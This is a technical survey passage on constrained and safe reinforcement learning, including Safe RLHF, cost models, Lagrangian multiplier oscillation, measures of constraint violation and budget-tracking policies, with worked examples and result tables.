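The method starts with people comparing pairs of answers to the same prompt. They judge which answer is more helpful and, as a separate question, which is more harmful. They also label each answer as safe or unsafe. A reward model, $r$, learns from the helpfulness judgments to score answers so that the probability of a person preferring answer $y$ to answer $y'$ is

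$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}} ,$$

where $x$ is the prompt. A separate cost model, $C$, learns from the harm comparisons in the same way. The safe and unsafe labels fix its zero point, so that a positive cost means unsafe and a negative one means safe. The language model then trains to achieve

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] \le 0 ,$$

where both means are over prompts and answers. An extra penalty keeps it close to the model it started from, so that it doesn't drift into text that merely scores well. The training algorithm is PPO-Lagrangian. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to prompts with images, updates the multiplier using a moving average of recent cost scores.

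*BeaverTails* (2023) reports that Safe RLHF shifted the Alpaca-7B model's cost scores lower. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the constraint the standard objective for constrained RLHF, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies it without retraining the language model. In one version, the model writes several answers, and a multiplier estimated from a small set of prompts determines how much weight cost gets in choosing among them.

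### Safe answers that offset unsafe ones

Unlike a count of collisions, these cost scores can be negative, so very safe answers can make up for unsafe ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". In the paper's example, a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The mean is −2.5, so the model satisfies the constraint even though the second answer is unsafe.

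Now suppose users send a long stream of independent prompts, each equally likely to be either of these two. If $C_i$ is the cost of the $i$-th answer, then with probability one

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C_i \to \mathbb{E}[C] = -2.5 , \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[C_i > 0] \to \mathbb{P}(C > 0) = 0.5 ,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[C_i>0]$ is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one. Every long stream therefore meets the sample-path constraint as well as the expected one, yet half of the answers are unsafe. Independent prompts create only one regime, so requiring each run to comply adds no protection. It would help if each deployment always received the same one of the two prompts, because the long-run average would then be −10 in some deployments and 5 in others.

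Markov's inequality doesn't limit how often a model's answers can have a high cost here, because costs can be negative. For example, a model with a cost of 1 on 90% of its answers and −34 on the rest has a mean cost of −2.5.

The scale of the scores makes the problem worse. In the labelling model that Peng and colleagues describe, the estimated probability that an answer with cost $C$ is unsafe is $e^C/(1+e^C)$, which is 0.7% for a cost of −5 and 0.005% for −10. Lowering a safe answer's cost from −5 to −10 barely changes the risk, but it allows another answer's cost to rise from 0 to 5, which raises that answer's probability of being unsafe from 50% to 99.3%. If each unsafe answer had a cost of 1 and each safe one a cost of 0, making a safe answer safer would not allow another answer to be less safe, and the long-run average cost would be the share of unsafe answers. The policy could still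 concentrate the unsafe answers on a few kinds of prompt, as in the air-mission study.

### Clipping each score

Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), which Peng and colleagues propose as a remedy, sets negative costs to zero before averaging. Apart from the usual penalty for departing from the starting model, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \lambda \max(C(x,y),\, 0)\right] .$$

With a budget of zero, the excess cost is the mean of the clipped cost. This mean is 2.5 in the two-prompt example, and it can be zero only if practically no answer is unsafe. Each update raises $\lambda$ in proportion to the excess cost. Since the excess is never negative, $\lambda$ never falls, but it has a ceiling. Peng and colleagues prove that if $\lambda$ can grow without bound, their formulation is equivalent to limiting the cost of every answer. With a ceiling, an unsafe answer's helpfulness can still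 outweigh its penalty.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) also clip the cost in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, but only after averaging it. In the two-prompt example, the mean of −2.5 is clipped to 0, so the unsafe answer incurs no penalty. They acknowledge that their objective enforces safety only in expectation, and argue that a limit on every answer would make training brittle.

Peng and colleagues tested directly for safety compensation by starting with a model whose mean cost was already below zero, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training under the expected constraint made it no safer, but RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers. They also trained two models whose mean cost started above zero. The table includes SACPO, which also limits mean cost but learns directly from preference data without reinforcement learning.

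| Starting model | Method | Mean cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% | – |
| | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% | −0.19 |
| | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% | – |
| | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
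| | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% | +2.90 |
| | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

On Llama 3.2, Safe RLHF brought the mean cost far below the limit, but 23% of answers were still unsafe by the cost model used in training. GPT-4, which judged a largely different set of prompts, rated fewer answers safe for every method and also ranked RePO safest. RePO had the lowest mean cost, so it is unclear from the table how much of its advantage comes from preventing safe answers from offsetting unsafe ones and how much from a stronger push towards safety overall. The experiment with the compliant starting model is better evidence for safety compensation.

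### A confident guarantee about the mean

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address a different weakness of Safe RLHF. The mean cost on a sample of prompts may be below the limit by luck. Their method, high-confidence RLHF, trains under a deliberately pessimistic constraint and then tests the model on held-out prompts. If the $m$ test answers have a mean cost of $\bar C$ and a standard deviation of $s$, the model passes when

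$$\bar C + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m} \;\le\; 0 ,$$

where $t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$ is a quantile of Student's t distribution. If it fails, the algorithm returns no model. Provided that the sample mean is normally distributed, the probability of returning a model whose expected cost is over the limit is at most $\delta$.

This is still a guarantee about an expectation. A model that scores −10 on half of all prompts and 5 on the other half has a standard deviation of 7.5. With 4,000 test prompts and $\delta = 0.1$, the left-hand side would be about −2.35, so the model would pass comfortably. Unlike the multiple in Tangri and Calliess's constraint, the multiple of the standard deviation here shrinks as the test set grows, because it allows for sampling error.

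In 30 trials with the small model Qwen2-1.5B and $\delta = 0.1$, high-confidence RLHF never returned a model over the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, the probability of seeing no failures in 30 trials would be about 4%. Chittepu and colleagues also tried limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12 on Llama 3.2, with one trial of each. High-confidence RLHF met all five limits, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged high-confidence RLHF's answers less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46% of comparisons and more harmful in 29%.

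The guarantee also assumes that the mix of prompts stays the same after training. As Chittepu and colleagues point out, harmful prompts that were rare in training may become common. The mean cost could then exceed the limit even if the model answered each prompt as before.

### Comparing whole distributions

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, compares the full cost distribution of the trained model with that of the model it started from, instead of controlling the mean. Let $Q(u)$ be the smallest value such that at least a share $u$ of answers have a cost at or below it. The paper aims for $Q_{\text{new}}(u) \le Q_{\text{old}}(u)$ at every $u$, a relation called first-order stochastic dominance. If this holds, the new model exceeds any given cost threshold no more often than the old one.

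Many pairs of distributions are not ordered in this way, so their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), trains on a relaxed constraint,

$$\int_0^1 w(u)\,\max\!\left(Q_{\text{old}}(u) - Q_{\text{new}}(u),\, 0\right) du \;\ge\; \kappa ,$$

where the weights $w(u)$ determine which parts of the distribution matter most. The integral adds up the improvements and ignores any deterioration, so meeting the constraint doesn't by itself certify dominance, as the paper acknowledges. Suppose half of the old model's answers have a cost of −5 and half have a cost of 5. If training changes these to −25 and 15, the unsafe answers have become worse. With equal weights, the integral is nevertheless $0.5 \times 20 = 10$, which satisfies the $\kappa = 10$ that the experiments used.

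With equal weights, the relaxed constraint is weaker than the limit on the mean that it replaces, because the improvements alone always add up to at least the net fall in the mean. Any model that lowers its mean cost by 10 therefore satisfies the constraint, but so do some models that don't, including the one in the example, whose mean falls by only 5. Weights that favour the upper quantiles are more useful, because making the safest answers even safer then counts for less. CVaR gives those answers zero weight.

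The results on Qwen2.5-3B, averaged over three seeds, fit this analysis. The cost model classified 93% of Safe RLHF's answers as safe, compared with 92% for RAD with equal weights and 88% for a RAD version that focuses on a single quantile. The five versions with more weight on high costs reached 94% to 97%. The CVaR version was the highest of these, even though its mean cost was higher than Safe RLHF's. It also scored lower on helpfulness under the reward model. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts, GPT-4o-mini judged the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28.6% of comparisons and more harmful in 24.9%, a difference well within the variation between seeds.

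### Adjustable caution

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train a single model whose caution the operator can adjust at the time of use. The operator chooses $\alpha$, the fraction of worst answers that counts, and training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G \mid x)\right]$$

over a range of values of $\alpha$. Here $G$ is the reward minus a penalty for departing from the starting model, so the worst answers are those with the lowest $G$, and the CVaR is taken separately for each prompt $x$. A small network converts $\alpha$ into a mixture of five sets of adjustments to the language model, which adds about 1% to its parameters.

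The main experiments trained Pythia-70M, a very small language model, at $\alpha = 0.1$, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The table gives results on a safety task at two other values of $\alpha$. The scores are harm costs with the sign reversed, so higher is safer.

| Training | Worst 20% of answers | Worst 80% of answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed at $\alpha = 0.1$ | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Fixed at $\alpha = 0.7$ | 5.47 | 9.16 |
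| Fixed at $\alpha = 0.9$ | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Adjustable | 8.54 | 9.19 |
| Separate model for each test setting | 8.58 | 9.21 |

The models trained at 0.1 and 0.7 score almost the same on the worst 80% of answers, a measure close to an ordinary average, but differ by three points on the worst 20%. The adjustable model nearly matches models trained for each setting. There is little reason to adjust it on this task, though, because the model trained at 0.1 does almost as well as the others on the worst 80%.

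The objective protects against occasional bad answers to a prompt, but it still averages over prompts. If a model only ever gives one answer to each of Peng and colleagues' two prompts, that answer is also the worst one, so every value of $\alpha$ gives the same result as the plain mean, and the safe prompt still offsets the unsafe one.

### When the cost model is wrong

All of these methods depend on a learned cost model, and Pandit and colleagues show that the one in Safe RLHF can misjudge harmless answers. It gave unsafe ratings to an answer that told a novelist to call a locksmith and to another that refused to help someone obtain government data and called the idea dangerous and unethical. They attribute such errors partly to sensitivity to keywords and partly to the comparisons used in training. Five answers to a prompt provide ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons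 can push a safe answer's cost above zero just because the other answers are safer. RePO is particularly vulnerable to these false alarms because it penalises every answer with a positive cost, however safe the other answers are.

High-confidence RLHF and RAD train their cost models on comparisons alone. Adding the same number to the scores of both answers leaves a comparison unchanged, so this training doesn't make zero the boundary between safe and unsafe. Shifting all the scores equally doesn't affect RAD's constraint, which depends only on differences between the old and new distributions. But it can change the reported shares of safe answers and which policies meet high-confidence RLHF's limit of zero.

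Pandit and colleagues' own cost model, trained directly on safety labels, agrees with human judgments about 92% of the time. Even that 8% error rate is twice the four-point gap between Safe RLHF, with 93% safe answers, and the best RAD version, with 97%. Liu and colleagues recommend having people score several answers to each prompt and averaging the worst of those scores, but leave this to future work.

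## Violations that cancel out during training

Training updates the policy thousands of times, and many guarantees apply only to the average cost across all these policies, so policies far below the cost limit can offset policies above it. The Lagrangian method, which researchers often prefer for large problems, tends to alternate between the two.

### How policies come to alternate

The Lagrangian method alternates between improving the policy on the penalised reward, $r - \lambda c$, and moving the multiplier $\lambda$ with the excess:

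$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\left(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_k - d)\right) ,$$

where $J_k$ is the expected cost of an episode under the $k$-th policy and $\eta$ is the step size.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route, with a reward of 10 and a mean cost of 40, or a slow route, with a reward of 6 and a mean cost of 10. The cost budget is 25. The fast route has the higher penalised reward when $\lambda$ is below 4/30, or about 0.133. After each policy update, the robot always takes the route with the higher penalised reward. $\lambda$ starts at 0 and has a step size of 0.01.

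| Round | Multiplier | Route | Expected cost | Excess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | Fast | 40 | +15 |
| 2 | 0.15 | Slow | 10 | −15 |
| 3 | 0 | Fast | 40 | +15 |
| 4 | 0.15 | Slow | 10 | −15 |

The costs average exactly 25, but every second policy is 60% over budget. The best policy within the budget picks either route with equal probability in each episode and earns 8. The updates never produce this policy, because no multiplier makes it better than both routes. With a step size of 0.001, the robot first takes the fast route nine times in a row, and then the routes alternate as before.

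Most real algorithms change the policy gradually, so the cost swings instead of jumping. The multiplier rises as long as the cost is over budget, so by the time the cost has come down to 25, the multiplier is above 0.133 and keeps pushing the cost lower. The multiplier then falls until the cost is back up to 25, and by then it is too low to stop the cost from rising further. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) observed such swings in small random problems where reward and safety conflicted. A larger step size made the swings faster, but no step size they tried made them smaller.

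### Adding up the excess

There are two common ways to total the excess over $K$ training episodes:

$$\text{weak violation} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (J_k - d) , \qquad \text{strong violation} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max(J_k - d,\, 0) .$$

After 100 rounds, the delivery robot has a weak violation of 0 and a strong violation of 750. (Zhou and colleagues' soft and hard sums make the same distinction.) Its regret, the total reward by which its policies fall short of the best permitted one, is also 0, because the fast route earns 2 more than that policy, the slow route earns 2 less, and the differences cancel. The robot's training is therefore perfect by both of the usual measures, weak violation and regret.

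Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, studied an agent that starts without knowing the transition probabilities, rewards or costs, and that estimates the value of uncertain actions optimistically so that it will try them. If the agent solves a linear programme before each episode, its strong violation over $K$ episodes grows no faster than about $\sqrt{K}$, so the average violation per episode shrinks towards zero. Lagrangian methods need less computation, but for these Efroni and colleagues could prove a $\sqrt{K}$ bound only on weak violation. They left open whether a stronger guarantee was possible.

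### Which policy goes into use

A bound on weak violation limits the expected cost of an external mixture of the $K$ training policies, because that cost is the average of the $J_k$, which is at most $d$ plus the weak violation divided by $K$. Theorists call this an average-iterate guarantee. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that the mixture requires storing every policy and that any single policy in it may break the limit by a wide margin. In practice, people normally deploy the last policy. The delivery robot's last policy has an expected cost of 40 if training stops after an odd number of rounds and 10 if it stops after an even number.

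If the strong violation is $R$, at most $R/\varepsilon$ policies can exceed the budget by $\varepsilon$ or more, but the last policy may be one of them. Suppose policies exceed the budget by 15 in square-numbered rounds (1, 4, 9, 16, ...) and stay within it in all others. After $K = 10{,}000$ rounds, the strong violation is $15\sqrt{K} = 1{,}500$, and only 1% of the policies were over budget, including the last one. A last-iterate guarantee excludes this case because it requires the $k$-th policy's excess to approach zero as $k$ grows.

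A good final policy also doesn't imply safe training. Liu, Li and Yang (2026) prove in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* that an agent can find a nearly optimal policy that exceeds the budget by at most $\varepsilon$ in about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions and $H$ is the length of an episode. This matches the best possible rate for learning without a budget. Finding a nearly optimal policy that stays within budget takes about $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ episodes, where $\zeta$ is the largest margin by which any policy stays under budget. They still measure violation during learning by the signed sum, and the policy in each episode is itself a mixture of several Lagrangian iterates.

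### Damping the swings

The alternation stops if the best policy changes smoothly with the multiplier. An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices random, has this effect. With a bonus of weight 2, the delivery robot's best policy takes the fast route with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(4-30\lambda)/2}} .$$

The same multiplier updates now give expected costs of 36.4, 27.1, 24.7 and 25.0 in the first four rounds, and the policy converges to choosing each route half the time.

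Müller and colleagues used this idea to answer the question that Efroni and colleagues had left open. Their algorithm adds an entropy bonus of weight $\tau$ and shrinks the multiplier by a factor of $1-\eta\tau$ at each update. The shrinking adds stability but introduces a bias, because the multiplier stops changing when $J_k - d = \tau\lambda$, which leaves the policy slightly over budget. A smaller $\tau$ reduces the bias but damps the swings more slowly, which helps explain why their bound on strong violation, $K^{0.93}$, is only just below $K$.

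*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) compensates for the bias by training against a tighter budget than the real one. In its algorithm, FlexDOME, the safety margin and $\tau$ both shrink in proportion to $k^{-1/6}$. The margin is large enough to cover the bias and, after an initial phase, the errors from limited data and unfinished optimisation. Strong violation then stops growing, apart from logarithmic factors. The margin also lowers the reward in every episode, and adding up $k^{-1/6}$ over $K$ episodes gives a regret of about $K^{5/6}$, compared with $\sqrt{K}$ for the linear programmes.

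The table compares FlexDOME with earlier methods, including UOpt-RPGPD, a Lagrangian algorithm from 2024. The third column shows how many times larger $K$ must be to halve the bound on the average violation per episode, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Method | Bound on strong violation | Increase in $K$ to halve the average | Last-iterate guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Efroni and colleagues, linear programmes | $\sqrt{K}$ | 4 times | No |
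| Müller and colleagues | $K^{0.93}$ | About 20,000 times | Yes |
| UOpt-RPGPD | $K^{6/7}$ | 128 times | Yes |
| FlexDOME | Constant | 2 times | Yes |

The constant for FlexDOME could be very large. The proof allows the maximum possible violation in every episode of the initial phase, whose length grows at least as fast as $H^9$, where $H$ is the number of steps per episode. With five steps, $H^9$ is already about two million, before any other factors. The algorithm also requires as an input the margin by which some policy can stay under budget, but not the policy itself.

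Zuo and colleagues tested FlexDOME on random problems with 20 states, five actions and five steps per episode. It kept violations near zero, while violations continued to accumulate under UOpt-RPGPD and the plain Lagrangian method. Removing the regularisation brought the oscillations back. But the team had multiplied the theoretical margin by $10^{-5}$ because it was too cautious, so the experiments support the algorithm's design more than its theoretical bound.

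Research on the last policy has progressed faster for the case where the agent can compute expected rewards and costs exactly. In the analysis by Müller and colleagues, the agent needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^{10}$ updates to reach a final policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward and of the budget. Lu and colleagues, who use discounted totals, reduce this to $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$, or to $1/\varepsilon^2$ if the policy comes close to its optimum before each change of the multiplier. Ignoring constants, these rates give ten billion, about 3,200 and 100 updates for $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

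### Starting from a policy known to be safe

An agent in an unknown environment can't tell that an action is unsafe before trying it, so it can't rule out violations from the first episode without some prior information. Algorithms that guarantee zero violation therefore start from a baseline policy whose expected cost is known to be below the budget. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Lee et al., 2024) identifies OptPess-LP, from 2021, as the first algorithm to combine this guarantee with regret that grows more slowly than $K$.

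Their own algorithm, DOPE+, adds an allowance for uncertainty to every estimated cost. The allowance is large enough that, with high probability, any policy within budget under the inflated costs is also within budget under the true ones. If the baseline has an expected cost of $d_b$, the leading term of the regret is about

$$\frac{H^{2.5}\, S\sqrt{AK}}{d - d_b} .$$

With a budget of 25, a baseline with a cost of 24 gives a bound ten times as large as one with a cost of 15. A cautious baseline is valuable because it leaves more room to explore.

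Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, show that the agent can find a more cautious baseline for itself. Let $m$ be the margin by which the original baseline is under budget and $m^*$ the largest margin of any policy. Their algorithm first searches for a policy with a margin of at least $m^*/2$, without exceeding the budget in expectation, and then uses that policy as its new baseline. The regret is about

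$$\frac{\sqrt{K}}{m^*} + \frac{1}{m\,m^*} ,$$

even if the rewards change arbitrarily between episodes. They prove that no safe algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors.

This algorithm can achieve "zero violation" while running some episodes with a policy whose expected cost exceeds the budget. Suppose a promising new policy has an expected cost of at most 45, the baseline costs 15 and the budget is 25. Before the episode, the agent picks the baseline with probability 2/3 and the new policy with probability 1/3. The expected cost is at most $\tfrac{2}{3}\times 15 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 45 = 25$, so the constraint holds. But in a third of such episodes the agent follows the new policy throughout, and the expected cost of those episodes may be as high as 45.

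Even without this draw, a strong violation of zero means only that each policy's *expected* cost is within budget. An agent that used Tetteh and Fleming's example policy throughout training would have a strong violation of zero, even though one episode in ten would cost four times the budget.

### Learning in one unending run

When the environment never resets, researchers usually add up the costs that the agent actually incurs:

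$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (c_t - d) .$$

This sum is signed, so steps with costs below the budget offset steps with costs above it, but they all belong to the same run. If the sum is at most about $\sqrt{T}$, the average cost of that run exceeds the budget by at most about $1/\sqrt{T}$. A high-probability bound of this kind therefore limits the average cost of an actual deployment, which the bounds for episodes don't.

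An agent that has only one run can't recover from a trap, so recent work assumes a weakly communicating problem, in which the agent can always get back to any state that matters in the long run. In *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, Yu, Baek and Lee (2026) prove that a suitable multiplier gives the correct optimal value in every such problem with finitely many states and actions, provided some policy meets the constraint. This was in doubt because stationary policies can approach some combinations of time shares but not reach them, as in the noisy and quiet rooms, but the proof shows that these gaps don't change the optimal value. For problems whose rewards, costs and transitions are linear in known features, their algorithm's regret and violation grow as about $T^{2/3}$, an improvement on $T^{3/4}$.

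For problems with a modest number of states, *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* reaches $\sqrt{T}$ for both, the best possible rate apart from logarithms. Over a million steps, and ignoring constants, the three rates correspond to an average excess of 0.032, 0.01 and 0.001 per step. The algorithm has no multiplier, because each change of the multiplier would alter the reward that the agent plans for and slow its learning. Instead, the agent observes its accumulated excess $z_t$ as part of the state, and each step's reward falls by

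$$\Phi(z_{t+1}) - \Phi(z_t) .$$

The function $\Phi$ is zero when the agent is under budget, rises slowly for a small excess and then linearly for a larger one. Over the whole run, the penalties add up to $\Phi$ at the final excess. An agent that goes far over budget halfway through but is back under it by the end has a total penalty of zero, the same as an agent that never exceeds the budget.

The guarantee covers a run whose length the designer chooses in advance. It assumes that the agent knows the rewards and costs, and that some stationary policy is exactly optimal and has the same long-run averages from every starting state. The two-room problem has no such policy. The computation takes polynomial time, but the number of operations grows as $S^2AT^{5/2}$. With $S=20$ states, $A=5$ actions and $T=10^6$ steps, it takes about $2\times10^{18}$ operations.

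### Overshoot on a benchmark

Large neural-network policies have no such guarantees, so their violations during training have to be measured. *CRAX* does this with a version of strong violation. If $\hat C(t)$ is the average episode cost measured after $t$ training steps, and training lasts from $T_0$ to $T_1$, the cumulative violation is

$$\frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)} \int_{T_0}^{T_1} \max\left(\hat C(t) - d,\, 0\right) dt .$$

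A value of 1 means the average overshoot during training equalled the whole budget. The alternating delivery robot would score 0.3. The benchmark also measures how early in training each method reaches a high reward, on a scale where 1 is roughly the best final reward of any constrained method.

The comparison covered four methods on the easiest level of eight simulated robot tasks, with 500 million training steps and ten seeds. P3O, which raises a penalty on cost when the policy is over budget, learned fastest on average, with a score of 0.59. It also had the highest cumulative violation on all but one of the tasks where any method went over budget. On Humanoid Velocity, where a humanoid robot must run without exceeding a speed limit, P3O's average overshoot was larger than the budget itself. PPO-Lagrangian and PPO-PID also went over budget during training on that task, but all three methods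 were within budget at the end, so a table of final results would show no difference in safety.

PPO-PID adjusts its multiplier with a controller designed to damp the swings. It had a lower cumulative violation than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either method exceeded the budget. It also learned almost as fast, scoring 0.48 to PPO-Lagrangian's 0.51.

The method that learned fastest didn't always have the most violation. FOCOPS learned fastest on three of the eight tasks, including two where a robot navigates among hazards, but P3O had higher cumulative violation on all three. On Humanoid Velocity, FOCOPS was the only method that never went over budget, but it barely learned to run.

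## Policies that keep track of what they have spent

Even a perfectly trained policy may be unable to keep every run within budget if it sees only the current state. The agent's remaining budget depends on the cost it has already incurred, which the state usually doesn't record.

### Two states and ten steps

*SCPO* (Mhamed and Gu, 2023) gives an example with two states, ten steps and a budget of 5. The agent starts in a free state and can stay or switch at each step. Suppose each step in the other state earns 1 and costs 1. One optimal plan is to spend five steps in the costly state and then leave for good. A policy that sees only the state can't follow this plan, because it has to treat the fifth costly step the same as the first. If it picks its state by coin toss at each of the ten steps, its mean cost equals the budget, but 38% of episodes exceed it.

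Switching at every step would also give exactly five costly steps, but this matches the budget only because 5 is half of the 10 steps. With a budget of 4, the only state-based policy that never goes over budget stays in the free state throughout and earns nothing.

Adding the total cost so far to the state solves the problem. The agent stays in the costly state while the total is below the budget, and otherwise leaves. By Mhamed and Gu's count, this change increases the number of states from 2 to 20. Merging all totals above 5, where the budget is already used up, leaves 14 states.

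A step counter would work just as well here, because nothing in the example is random. But if each step in the costly state had a 50% chance of costing 1, one agent might have spent 1 after five such steps while another had spent 5, and only a record of the cost would distinguish them.

Mhamed and Gu also trained two policies, one with its total cost so far as an input and one without, for a ball-shaped robot that earns reward for speed and incurs a cost of 1 for every step above a speed limit. Both policies earned similar rewards. The robot accelerated and then held a constant speed under the policy with the total, but accelerated and then slowed down under the other. Mhamed and Gu suggest that the policy without the total probably anticipated a violation but couldn't detect when one was close.

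### A penalty once the budget is gone

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining budget, $z_t$, to the state. It starts at $d$ and changes at each step according to

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma} .$$

While $z_t$ is at least zero, the agent receives its usual reward. Once $z_t$ is negative, it receives a penalty of $n$ at every step instead. Costs can't be negative, so a run that has gone over budget stays over. The agent maximises its expected total reward, as in any unconstrained problem. Because only the environment changes, the method works with almost any reinforcement learning algorithm.

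With an infinite penalty, even a tiny chance of going over budget makes the expected loss infinite. Sootla and colleagues prove that if an optimal policy for the infinite-penalty problem has a finite expected loss, it is also the best policy among those that stay within budget with probability one. In practice $n$ has to be finite, and for that case they assume bounded rewards that meet a technical continuity condition, a closed and bounded set of actions, and transition probabilities that vary continuously with the state and action. The optimal policy then needs only the state and the remaining budget as inputs, and its value approaches the infinite-penalty value as $n$ grows. They acknowledge that in some settings the policy itself may still be a poor approximation.

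A finite penalty makes rare violations worthwhile. In one task, Sootla and colleagues use a penalty of $n = 200$ for each step spent over budget, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step. Ignoring discounting, an agent with 100 steps left would lose about 20,000 by going over budget, so it would accept a risk of up to about 1 in 20,000 for an extra reward of 1. If the penalty applied only once, the agent would accept a risk of up to about 1 in 200.

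The penalty also stays the same however much more cost the agent incurs, so an agent that is already over budget has no reason to limit further cost. To address this, Mhamed and Gu's method multiplies each reward by a power of the estimated probability that the episode will stay within budget, and subtracts a penalty on cost that grows as that probability falls. Between two actions equally likely to break the budget, the agent then prefers the one with the lower cost.

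Discounting causes a different problem. With $\gamma = 0.99$, dividing by $\gamma$ at each step makes an unspent budget of 25 grow to 100 after 138 steps. From then on, the agent can incur a cost of 1 at every step without exceeding its budget, because the discounted sum of those costs is 100. Staying within budget with probability one therefore does little to limit late costs unless $\gamma$ is 1, the value Sootla and colleagues use for costs in their experiments.

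They trained most methods with five seeds and tested each policy on 100 runs. On a pendulum swing-up task, no test run exceeded the budget when they applied their method to PPO, TRPO or SAC, though 500 runs without a violation can't establish that the probability of staying within budget is exactly one. Some runs exceeded the budget with the Lagrangian versions of these algorithms and with CPO. On a double pendulum, Lagrangian TRPO and CPO met the limit on average by pursuing reward from some starting positions and safety from others. Sauté TRPO had the best overall performance on this task. On a harder navigation task, it still exceeded the budget in a few runs and gave up most of the reward in a few others.

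To find out whether the agent needs to see its remaining budget, Sootla and colleagues kept the penalty but removed $z_t$ from the state. The double-pendulum agent then left much of its budget unused and performed much worse. Removing $z_t$ did little harm on the swing-up task, where every run began near the same position and spent its budget on a similar schedule. Training works best with a moderate penalty $n$, although the theorem calls for the largest possible one. On the double pendulum, raising $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced the number of outliers, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 produced more of them, which the team attributes to numerical problems.

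The method lets the operator change the budget after training, because the budget is just the starting value of $z_t$. Policies trained on random budgets between 5 and 100 stayed within budgets of 40 and 80 more reliably than policies trained only on a budget of 60.

The method doesn't prevent violations during training. A successor called Simmer varies the budget on a schedule during training, according to a brief description in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* credits Simmer with safer exploration. Tracking the budget also doesn't guarantee a safe policy at the end of training. In Tetteh and Fleming's runs on dense-hazard navigation, agents that could observe their remaining budget still had episodes with very high cost.

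### Updating the multiplier after deployment

In a task that never ends, a fixed total budget eventually runs out, so it is more natural to limit the long-run average cost. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) adds the Lagrange multiplier to the state and keeps updating it after deployment.

In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in region 1 and at least a third in region 2. It earns a reward of 1 for each step in region 0. From there it must move to region 1 or 2, where it can stay or return to region 0. An agent that always picks one of its two options at random spends a third of its time in each region, which is optimal.

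No choice of multipliers makes this policy the only optimal one. The requirements are minimums, so each step in region 1 adds $\lambda_1$ to the reward and each step in region 2 adds $\lambda_2$. If both are below 1, the agent returns to region 0 as often as it can, which is half the time. If $\lambda_1$ is above 1 and larger than $\lambda_2$, the agent stays in region 1 forever. If both are exactly 1, every policy is equally good.

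Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore train a policy that takes the multipliers as an input and learns the best behaviour for each value. The deployed agent starts with all multipliers at zero and updates them every $T_0$ steps. For a cost limit, the update is the usual one with step size $\eta$, except that it replaces the policy's expected cost with $\bar c_k$, the agent's average cost per step over the last $T_0$ steps. As long as the multiplier stays above zero, it is a running record of how far the agent's cost has exceeded the limit.

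The three-region example uses $\eta = 0.5$ and $T_0 = 10$. While the agent keeps returning to region 0, it spends half its time in regions 1 and 2 combined, but the requirements add up to two-thirds, so it falls further and further short of the requirement for at least one of them. When that region's multiplier is the larger of the two and passes 1, the agent stays there, and the multiplier falls by $0.5 \times (1 - \tfrac13) = \tfrac13$ every ten steps. None of the policies the agent switches between meets both requirements, but its behavior averaged over time does. The same kind of alternation is a problem when training has to produce one final policy, as with the delivery robot and its two routes.

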